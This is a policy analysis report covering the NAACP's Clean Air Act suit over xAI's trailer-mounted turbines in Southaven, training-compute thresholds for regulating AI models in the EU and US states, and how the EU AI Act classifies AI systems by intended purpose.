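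The rule that Whitlock relied on lists fifteen exemptions, including one for "mobile sources" but none for temporary ones. The NAACP argues that Mississippi could not add an exemption for temporary sources by letter, because the EPA had approved the state plan without one. The plaintiffs also dispute that the turbines are mobile. According to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, they say that each machine weighs more than 200,000 pounds (about 90 tonnes) and is 100 feet (30 metres) long. They also describe concrete pads, gas lines, transformers and exhaust stacks at least as tall as a three-storey building. xAI replied that the turbines were mobile, that the plaintiffs had no right to sue, and that citizen suits under the Act were unconstitutional.

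In June the federal government asked to join the case and have it dismissed. In *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), Department of Justice lawyers described Grok as a matter of "paramount national security". They cited a Pentagon official's statement that a government version of the model had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran. They argued that the government should be able to dismiss a citizen's case it considers harmful, because penalties go to the US Treasury and the power to enforce federal law belongs to the executive branch. Kanu and Wittenberg (2026), in *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*, reported that the EPA's administrator backed the motion in July. Six months earlier, the agency had written that it regulated portable turbines as stationary sources.

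On 19 October, US District Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but refused to let it end the suit. She found that Congress meant individuals to be able to sue even when federal and state governments decline to act. She also did not consider the national security concerns "relevant" to that question, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

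Brown's second ruling, on 30 October, addressed the classification and rejected all three of xAI's grounds for dismissing the case. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* quotes the finding that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's plan. Brown also held that the court did not have to follow the state regulator's interpretation, as TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* reported.

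In ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge decides points of law and assumes the plaintiffs' account of the facts is true. Brown has decided that the mobile-source exemption does not cover turbines like the ones the NAACP describes. Nobody disputes that the turbines sit on trailers, that xAI has no permits for them, or that the state told the company it needed none. The tonnages and the harm to neighbours are still allegations. At the end of October, Brown had not decided whether xAI is liable, what it might have to pay, or whether to grant the NAACP's early May request for an order stopping the turbines.

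Mississippi's Permit Board held a hearing on 9 and 10 November and upheld the permit for the 41 permanent turbines (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). That permit does not cover the trailer turbines, so the decision does not change the lawsuit. By 30 November the government had asked Brown for permission to appeal the refusal to dismiss the case (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

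### Speed and security against health and equal treatment

The main argument for xAI is that trailer-mounted turbines save time. The wait for some large gas turbines can exceed five years, while a trailer-mounted unit can be running within weeks. The largest AI sites are growing so quickly that a developer who waits a year for a permit may fall well behind. Mississippi also told the court that shutting the turbines down would cause immediate and substantial disruption to the state's economy.

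The wait might have been shorter than that. xAI's subsidiary began work at Southaven in August 2025, then applied for the permanent plant's permit and received it by March 2026, so the process took less than eight months. Officials hurried that application, though, and a permit for the trailer turbines would probably have required better pollution controls on the 13 largest, which lacked the catalytic equipment the others had. Still, the exemption seems to have saved xAI months rather than years.

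The national security argument is serious, but it has no bearing on whether a turbine is mobile. A trailer-mounted turbine would emit the same gases if it powered a shopping centre. Security matters more to the choice of remedy, because judges weigh the public interest when deciding whether to order a shutdown. The government would still need to show that the military's work depends on these turbines, and its general account of Grok's importance does not establish that. xAI owns other computing capacity nearby, including Colossus 1, which Anthropic uses, although moving the military's work may not be easy.

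The people who live near the plant are on the other side. The NAACP says that nine schools are within three miles and that the county's ozone already exceeds the federal standard. One of its members, a nurse who lives less than a mile away, wears earplugs at night because of the noise. These facts don't show how much illness the turbines have caused. A permit would have required xAI to model the turbines' effect on local air before running them, but the exemption removed that requirement and the public's chance to comment.

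The exemption was also unfair to other companies. Amazon waited more than eight months for a permit at Didcot that covers only standby generators, and a company building a 495 MW gas plant on ordinary foundations in Mississippi would have needed permits first. However, xAI asked the regulator before bringing in the turbines and received a written answer, and it would be harsh to fine a company heavily for relying on that. This argument is weaker for the more than 40 turbines that xAI added after the EPA published its view in January 2026.

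### Correcting a class after the plant is running

Wheels and a short stay are reasonable signs that an engine is small and will soon be gone. They stop being useful when a company parks 69 turbines together, because the rule looks at each machine separately and the harm depends on their total emissions. xAI could qualify without disguising anything because manufacturers already sold large turbines on trailers. If the state had measured total emissions instead, the trailers would have made no difference.

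The federal definition already covered a turbine mounted on a vehicle, so outdated law was not the problem. The state chose a different reading in four days. Officials can misclassify something even when the law covers it, particularly when the applicant is in a hurry and the state wants the investment.

A court can correct such a mistake when the regulator will not, as Brown did over the objections of a state agency and the federal government, but only after someone sues. The NAACP needed members living nearby and two environmental law organisations to bring the case, and eight and a half months passed between the first turbines and the complaint. The plant grew from 27 to 69 turbines while the case was pending. Under the state's schedule, most of the temporary turbines will be gone by next April, and an appeal could easily last longer than that.

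Penalties could still make a late ruling matter, but probably not much in this case. The maximum penalty for one continuous violation over the 455 days from 1 August 2025 to the ruling of 30 October 2026 is about $57 million. If the court counted one violation for each of the NAACP's three claims, the maximum would be about $170 million, which is less than 1 per cent of the $20 billion that xAI has announced for Southaven. The court could count violations differently, for example by turbine, but it could also reduce the penalty because of the state's letter.

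The ruling applies to Mississippi's plan, and other federal trial courts do not have to follow it. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rejects Government’s Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits* (2026) predicts that the two October decisions will lead to appeals with consequences for data centres elsewhere. An appeal court's decision would carry more weight, but the EPA could still change the federal classes with a new rule.

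A mobile category for turbines should at least come with emissions standards. Mississippi exempted xAI's turbines from permits by classifying them as mobile, although there were no federal mobile-source standards for turbines to replace the permits. If the EPA writes those standards, manufacturers will have to certify each model before selling it. But certification limits only the emissions of each turbine, not the number a company may place near a town.

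## How well does training compute sort AI models?

Regulators can inspect a turbine or a data centre, but nobody can tell how dangerous a trained model is by looking at the numbers in it. Tests help, but they are expensive, and the most informative ones require a trained model. Training compute appeals to lawmakers partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts.

### The thresholds and what they trigger

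The EU's AI Act has a broad class of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products, but its definition includes no numerical threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model should normally count if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or make images or video from text. That much compute is typical for a model with a billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

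The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts. It raised the threshold because the smallest models among its examples came from universities and research charities, which it did not mean to cover. The threshold is only indicative. Under the guidelines, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP still counts as general-purpose.

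Companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation duties if they meet certain conditions.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. Its provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The open-source exemption does not cover these models. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission has been able to investigate and fine providers only since 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). For models already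 on the market in August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

California and New York use a threshold ten times higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Lawyers at Davis Polk note that both states count later fine-tuning as well as the original training run.

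Both laws also have a revenue test. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A well-funded start-up with few customers could therefore train one of the world's largest models and face only the lighter duties.

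SB 53 is already in force. It also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical incidents (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). New York's law will apply from January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). New York's law does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models.

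Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the other two. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets safety duties for systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP.

The 10^26 FLOP threshold entered US policy through President Biden's executive order of October 2023. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) recounts that the order required developers to report their safety test results for any model above the threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before xAI released Grok-3, the first public model that Epoch AI places above 10^26 FLOP.

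Legislators have continued to copy the compute threshold. It appeared in a Utah bill that died in 2026 after the White House called the bill "unfixable", and it is in the FRONTIER Act, now before the US House. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the House bill would stop states from imposing several of these duties.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
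|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23, indicative | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | In force |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25, presumption | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency report, plus a safety framework above $500 million in revenue | In force |
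| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | As in California | Applies from January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Safety duties | In force |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | Reports on safety testing | Revoked in January 2025 |

### Entering and leaving the EU's top class

A provider must estimate a model's total training compute before it begins the large pre-training run, when the model learns general abilities from a huge amount of data. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it made the estimate. If the estimate is lower, the provider must track the total during training and after release, in case it crosses the threshold later.

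With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission expects evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark scores and details of the model's design and training data. The Commission does not accept a promise to reduce the risks as grounds for an exception, because it regards reducing them as part of complying with the duties. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties stop, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

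The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the European Commission does not treat this as a fixed level. But the threshold for presuming that a model has these capabilities has stayed at 10^25 FLOP. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for Grok 4, used about fifty times that amount. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP was among the largest in the world in 2023, but its provider can now argue that it is nowhere near the most advanced, and the Commission has said it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold.

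Not all lawyers read the Act this way. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that advanced capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for classification, and that a model must also present a systemic risk under the Act's separate definition. On that reading, a provider could admit that its model is among the most capable and still contest the classification. The Commission leaves some room for this argument, but the provider could not rely on its safeguards to make it.

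The Commission can also put a model below 10^25 FLOP in the class. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, using criteria in an annex to the Act. Only one of these criteria concerns compute, and others include the number of parameters, the kinds of input and output, and the number of users. After six months, a provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider.

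*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for using this power on ESM3, a model that designs proteins. ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold, but its unusual inputs and outputs are among the properties that could justify designation. It would first have to qualify as a general-purpose model, because only those can be in the top class. ESM3 does not write text or make pictures, and the Commission's examples exclude a model built only for weather or physical systems. Supporters of designation would have to show that working with proteins involves enough distinct tasks to count as general.

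### A training run in numbers

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second at its theoretical peak, and the run achieves 35 per cent of that on average. The Commission's hardware-based formula multiplies four quantities:

*C = N × L × H × U*

Training compute is *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*, where *N* is the number of chips, *L* the time in seconds, *H* the peak speed of each chip and *U* the average utilisation. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds. The chips have a combined peak speed of 10^19 FLOP/s, so at 35 per cent utilisation they deliver 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Multiplying that by the time gives about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

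The developer would pass the EU's 10^23 indication about eight hours into the run and the 10^25 presumption on day 34. It would need eleven months to reach California's threshold. A developer with 100,000 of the same chips could reach that threshold in 33 days.

A provider can also calculate the total from the model's design. For a common type of language model, the Commission approximates the total as six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of a word in the training data. A model with 300 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, the same total as in the hardware example.

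Providers may estimate training compute by any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30 per cent. If a provider reports 2.7 × 10^25, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.9 to 3.5 × 10^25, all of which is above the threshold. But a provider who honestly estimates 9 × 10^24 may have used 1.1 × 10^25, which is also above it.

The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision. Chips can do more operations per second if they round numbers more coarsely, so a developer who switches to coarser arithmetic could report a higher total for the same chips running for the same 90 days.

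### What belongs in the total

Developers now do a lot of work on a model after pre-training. They fine-tune it on specialised data, train it on text written by other models, and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. The Commission's general rule is that a provider should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including any compute that directly changed its parameters.

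Fine-tuning by the original provider therefore counts toward the model's total training compute. If the provider uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train a model and another 3 × 10^24 to fine-tune it, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

Under the Commission's indicative rule, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the worked example, that would be more than 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP would normally take on no duties as a provider, although that is fifty times the amount that indicates a general-purpose model. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach a third today and describes the rule as forward-looking.

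The American laws could have the opposite problem. Suppose one company publishes a model that took 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^24. If officials add the two together, as the wording of the state laws suggests, the second company would count as having made a frontier model after doing only 2 per cent of the computation.

The annex on counting compute does not mention reinforcement learning by name, but the general rule covers this kind of training because it changes the model's parameters. The Commission's treatment of synthetic data suggests that the many attempts a model makes during this training also count, even though most may be useless. A developer that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out the compute used to train a separate model that scores the attempts.

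Distillation is the hardest case for sorting models by training compute. A developer has a large "parent" model produce answers and trains a smaller model to imitate them, which transfers much of the parent's ability for far less compute. The smaller model's total does not include the compute used to train the parent, but it does include the compute used to generate the answers, unless they are publicly accessible. The exception exists because public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

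The exception for publicly accessible data can determine whether a model is above the systemic-risk threshold. In a hypothetical case, a parent model with a trillion parameters generates ten trillion tokens, and the developer uses the best trillion to train a smaller model with 100 billion parameters. Generating text takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so generating the data takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP, while training the smaller model takes only 6 × 10^23. If the developer keeps the data private, the compute used to generate it counts, and the smaller model is above the threshold. If the data is publicly accessible, that compute doesn't count, and the same model's total is less than a tenth of the threshold.

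The Commission also leaves out safety evaluations, which makes sense because a developer should not move closer to a stricter class by testing more. It excludes exploratory research too, where developers look for better training methods using compute that does not go into the final model. This exclusion is practical, but it rewards developers who experiment more and then do a smaller final run. GPT-5 may be an example, since Epoch AI estimates that its final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's but that its total development, including experiments, probably used more.

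### How many models cross each threshold

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries, starting with GPT-4 from March 2023 and ending in mid-2025. Another 22 models are probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI cannot rule them out. Only two of the 33, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26, and the one for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Epoch AI has no estimate for eight of the 33 and included them because of their quality and their developers' resources.

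Most of the other figures are rough. When a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the model's benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true total was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly put the model above the threshold. Of the 25 listed models with estimates, nine are below 2 × 10^25 FLOP, close enough to the threshold for such an error to matter.

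Forecasts face the same gaps in the data. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) first estimates how fast the industry's total AI compute will grow. Past growth suggested 6.3 times a year, while a more detailed analysis of chip supply suggested 3.4 times. The paper gives the second figure three times as much weight, for an estimate of about 4.1 times a year. It then assumes that 40 per cent of this compute will go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.

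Kumar and Manning next divided the training compute among models of different sizes. The split was fairly steady in data from 2017 to 2023, with most of the compute going to the biggest models. In 2023, about 90 per cent went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They assumed that this pattern would continue, and that the largest model each year would take between 5 and 50 per cent of the total. Their simulation then drew models at random until it had used up the compute available in each size range.

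The median estimate was 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent range of 103 to 306. For models above 10^26 FLOP, the median was 81 and the range was 45 to 148. These are probably underestimates, especially for 10^25, because the underlying database leaves out less notable models. The number of models that the EU will regulate will also differ, because some developers will release their models only in other countries, and companies that heavily modify existing models may add to the count.

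Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts instead from spending on the largest training run, and projects more models above 10^26 FLOP.

| Forecast | Threshold (FLOP) | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | About 10 to 80 |
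| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

The forecasts are closer than they look, because if the number of models in Epoch AI's central scenario grows at a steady rate between 2027 and 2030, it will reach about 120 at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range. But the ranges mean different things, since Epoch AI's come from separate "conservative" and "aggressive" scenarios for investment and competition.

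Nobody can yet check Epoch AI's figure for the start of 2027, although that date is only weeks away. Its published list stops in mid-2025, and in September 2026 its summary of key findings still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. According to the same summary, training compute for leading language models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run should have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026. Either developers have done runs that large without publishing enough detail for an estimate, or growth in the largest runs has slowed as companies put their chips to other uses.

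The number of models above a fixed compute threshold is likely to grow, so that class will stop being exceptional, as with a fixed megawatt threshold for data centres. Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest so far. Under it, the median count stays at 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. Regulators could staff this system more easily, but a developer could not be sure of its model's class because a rival might announce a bigger one.

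### The case for a first filter

Most supporters of compute thresholds defend them only as a way to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler take this view in their 2024 paper, a standard defence of thresholds, and argue that training compute should not decide what safety measures a developer takes. Matteo Pistillo and colleagues also defend thresholds as a trigger for scrutiny. The EU partly follows this approach, since developers can contest a model's classification and the Commission can designate models below the threshold, but the full duties apply from the moment a model crosses the threshold.

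Bommasani and colleagues list three practical advantages of classifying models by training compute: developers have fairly well-established ways to measure it, they can estimate it before they build the model, and the companies that run the data centres may be able to check it. Benchmark scores have none of these advantages before training, so a regulator who waits for test results may learn that a model is dangerous only after copies exist.

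A high threshold also spares small developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can do the largest runs, and only once or twice a year each, so rules tied to those runs impose little on everyone else. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* estimates that reaching 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, costs tens of millions of dollars, which excludes nearly all universities and start-ups. But companies announced about two models a month above that threshold in 2024, so the argument is stronger for a threshold nearer the frontier.

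Compute also correlates with capability, which is why Epoch AI can estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores. The correlation is weaker among the leading models, which regulators most want to tell apart. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. This is not a problem for a filter at 10^25 FLOP, because all of these models are probably well above that level, but it would be for a rule that ranked models by compute and gave the strictest duties to the biggest.

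### What the number misses

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that governments should avoid compute thresholds because compute is a poor proxy for risk. Much of her disagreement with Heim and Koessler is about what the threshold is for. Hooker is right that a compute threshold is a poor way to identify dangerous models. Supporters can reply that it only has to identify models worth examining, but that is enough only if the regulator examines those models and also looks for dangerous ones below the threshold.

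Risk depends heavily on how people use a model, which training compute doesn't measure. Bommasani and colleagues count this among the main weaknesses of training compute, along with the large differences in compute between models for text, images and other kinds of data. For example, the 10^24 FLOP used to train the protein model ESM3 is modest for a language model but very large for a protein model. Biden's executive order addressed this with a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which ESM3 would have crossed. The EU instead relies on designation, so officials have to notice the model first.

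Efficiency gains cause errors in the same direction. Better training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, so a model below the threshold today may be as capable as one that was above it two years ago. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that thresholds may need very frequent updates. Supporters can answer that the biggest developers benefit from the same gains, so the most capable models should still be among the largest. That answer is good enough if regulators are worried about the frontier, but not if they are worried about a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a weapon, because models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP will eventually have it. Lowering the threshold to cover those models would also bring in many harmless ones.

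GPT-5 is an awkward case for both sides. It replaced GPT-4.5 as OpenAI's flagship, although its final training run used less compute. Epoch AI's low-precision estimate for GPT-4.5 was 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is about right, GPT-5 was below the threshold that California later adopted but probably still exceeded the EU's lower one. Epoch AI attributed the drop to temporary conditions, mainly that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to scale up the later stages of training, and expected GPT-6 to use more compute.

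*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pre-training compute as its example of a proxy that can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and test-time compute now matter more to what models can do. Test-time compute is the compute a model uses to answer a question, and an operator can often get better answers by letting the model work for longer. Regulators can count reinforcement learning towards training compute, as the Commission's general rule does, but they cannot count test-time compute this way because it is not part of training.

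*Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds that none imposes duties based on compute used after training. It also summarises work by Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos on four ways to build a highly capable model below a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model, or use an unusually large amount of compute when running the model. *Beyond Training* concludes that training compute is still useful for early screening but cannot be the basis for governing what happens afterwards.

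The EU partly addresses this by requiring providers in the top class to assess risks throughout a model's life, including changes after release. The requirement covers only models already in that class. If an operator gets much better results from a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP by running it for longer, the model's training compute is still below the 10^25 threshold. The Commission could designate the model as top-class, but it would need evidence of what the model can do when run for longer.

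These weaknesses are a reason to use compute together with other measures. Bommasani and colleagues recommend against using it alone, and the NeurIPS paper suggests studying hybrid thresholds that combine compute with test results. A hybrid would cost more to run, but officials could test only models above a fairly low compute threshold. That would keep the main advantage of a filter while making the strictest duties depend on what a model can do.

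Any of these schemes would need reliable compute figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing rules rely on developers to report their own totals, and that no government has an independent technical way to check them. Data centre operators could provide evidence, but a developer can split its training between operators or do it in its own data centres. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to recommend by 16 November whether independent verification of AI developers should become mandatory.

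Outside estimates can catch only large errors in a developer's reported training compute. Analysts working from benchmark scores would probably notice if a developer reported a tenth of its real total. But their estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so they could not tell 9 × 10^24 operations from 1.1 × 10^25.

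## How does the EU AI Act sort AI deployments, and where do new kinds fit?

Training compute is used to classify AI models, but most of the EU AI Act's duties apply to AI systems, the finished tools that people use. The Act classifies systems mainly by intended purpose, the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider is the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

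### The tests in order

A provider must first determine whether its product is an AI system, because software that only follows fixed rules falls outside the Act. It then checks the product against the list of banned uses. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. A company that breaks one of these bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

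A system can become high-risk through product law. Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. If one of these laws requires an outside body to assess a product, an AI system is high-risk when it is that product or a safety component of it.

An AI system can also become high-risk through its use. Annex III names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses listed under each area count. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of an accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering. The system is not high-risk under the law-enforcement heading, because the firm is meeting its own legal duties and is not acting for the police.

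Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document how each system works, allow for human oversight and show that they comply before selling it. Having a person make the final decision does not remove a system from the high-risk class, since the Act requires human oversight of every system in that class.

The Act exempts some systems that have a listed use but do only a minor part of the work. These systems perform a narrow procedural task, improve something a person has already finished, check past decisions for unusual patterns, or prepare material for a later assessment. Providers judge for themselves whether a system qualifies, but must document their reasoning and enter the system in an EU database. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means processing personal data to evaluate things such as someone's performance, reliability or behaviour.

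Transparency duties depend on what a system does, whatever its purpose. Providers must make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when emotion recognition is being used on them.

Everything else, including spam filters and the AI in video games, falls into a residual class often called minimal risk. The Act allows these systems by default. Providers and deployers must still support their staff's understanding of AI, but the Act sets no particular level.

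| Test | Example | Consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | Social scoring | Ban | February 2025 for most bans |
| Product law (Annex I) | AI that controls a surgical robot's safety functions | High-risk duties | 2 August 2028 |
| Listed use (Annex III) | Ranking job applicants | High-risk duties | 2 December 2027 |
| Minor task within a listed use | Scheduling interviews | Documentation and registration | 2 December 2027 |
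| Contact with people, or synthetic content | Shop chatbot | Notices and marking | 2 August 2026 |
| None of the above | Spam filter | No specific duties | Not applicable |

Many guides class systems with transparency duties as "limited risk", a level between high and minimal. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) leaves that level out because legal scholars have argued that it is not a distinct level of risk. This fits the way the duties work, since they can also apply to high-risk systems. For example, a chatbot that interviews and scores job applicants is high-risk and also has to tell them that it is a machine.

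### Three systems, step by step

A program that reads CVs and ranks applicants for a recruiter is high-risk under the draft guidelines, even if the recruiter can override the ranking. It is not a prohibited practice and no product law covers it, but recruitment is a listed use. The exemption does not apply, because scoring applicants is a judgement about them and also counts as profiling. The provider will have to meet the high-risk duties from December 2027.

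The same tests give a different result for an online shop's chatbot that answers questions about deliveries. Its use is neither banned nor listed as high-risk, and it is not a safety component. Because it talks to customers, the provider has to ensure they know it is an AI system. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency*, this notice is unnecessary if the software instead suggests answers to an employee, who then replies to the customer.

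A program that writes job descriptions is a borderline case. A job description can strongly affect who gets hired, especially if the program's criteria for a suitable candidate come from biased past hiring. According to the European Commission, the program is exempt from the high-risk category if a recruiter supplies the tasks and required qualifications and the program only turns them into text, because that is a narrow procedural task. If the program works out the necessary qualifications itself from a short description of the post, it is high-risk.

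That line is reasonable but hard to keep to. A provider could cross it with a software update. If the program runs on a general language model, a recruiter may be able to cross it by leaving the qualifications blank and asking for suggestions.

The class can also depend on who may use the results, even when the calculation is identical. A program that ranks vacancies for a job-seeker, who is the only person to see the results, is outside the listed use. A program that suggests vacancies to job-seekers through an employment agency is high-risk, because the agency's staff may rely on it when they decide whom to refer.

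These examples may still change. The consultation closed in July 2026, and the Commission has said it will adopt the final version of the guidelines by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance company. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### How general-purpose models broke the original scheme

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act sorted AI by levels of risk tied to particular uses. This suited a CV ranker or an exam-marking program, whose provider knows what customers will do with it. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT. The model behind it could write a poem, mark an essay or assess a loan application, and OpenAI had not designed it for any one of those tasks.

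Sorting by intended purpose works poorly for a general-purpose model. If officials look only for a specific stated purpose, the model falls into the residual class, even though thousands of high-risk products may depend on it. If they count every possible purpose, every such model is high-risk, including one that a school uses only to write newsletters.

The European Parliament research note *AI Act* (2025) records that Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added a chapter on general-purpose models during negotiations. The Act regulates systems according to risk and these models according to capability, and it presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in the top class. The duties for these models took effect 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Lawmakers already had a bill under negotiation, so a government starting without one would probably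 have taken longer.

The new chapter gave model developers duties of their own, but it did not settle how to classify a general-purpose assistant, which is a system and not only a model. Under a European Commission proposal, an assistant's intended purpose would include high-risk uses if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising shows the assistant sorting job applications.

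This reading prevents providers from avoiding the rules by being vague, but the Act's wording gives them a counterargument. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider has specified and treats foreseeable misuse separately, so a provider could argue that it never specified recruitment. The Commission would probably answer that a claim to do everything includes recruitment, and a court may have to decide.

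Providers can avoid the dispute by clearly excluding every listed use. A company that then adapts the assistant to rank applicants changes the assistant's intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider normally has to help by supplying documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer could therefore have to give the authorities a technical account of a system it did not build, with no right under this rule to get the information from the company that built it.

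### What changed in July 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III were due to begin. It delayed those duties by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the duties for products under Annex I by a year, to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the new dates will not move automatically if the standards are late again.

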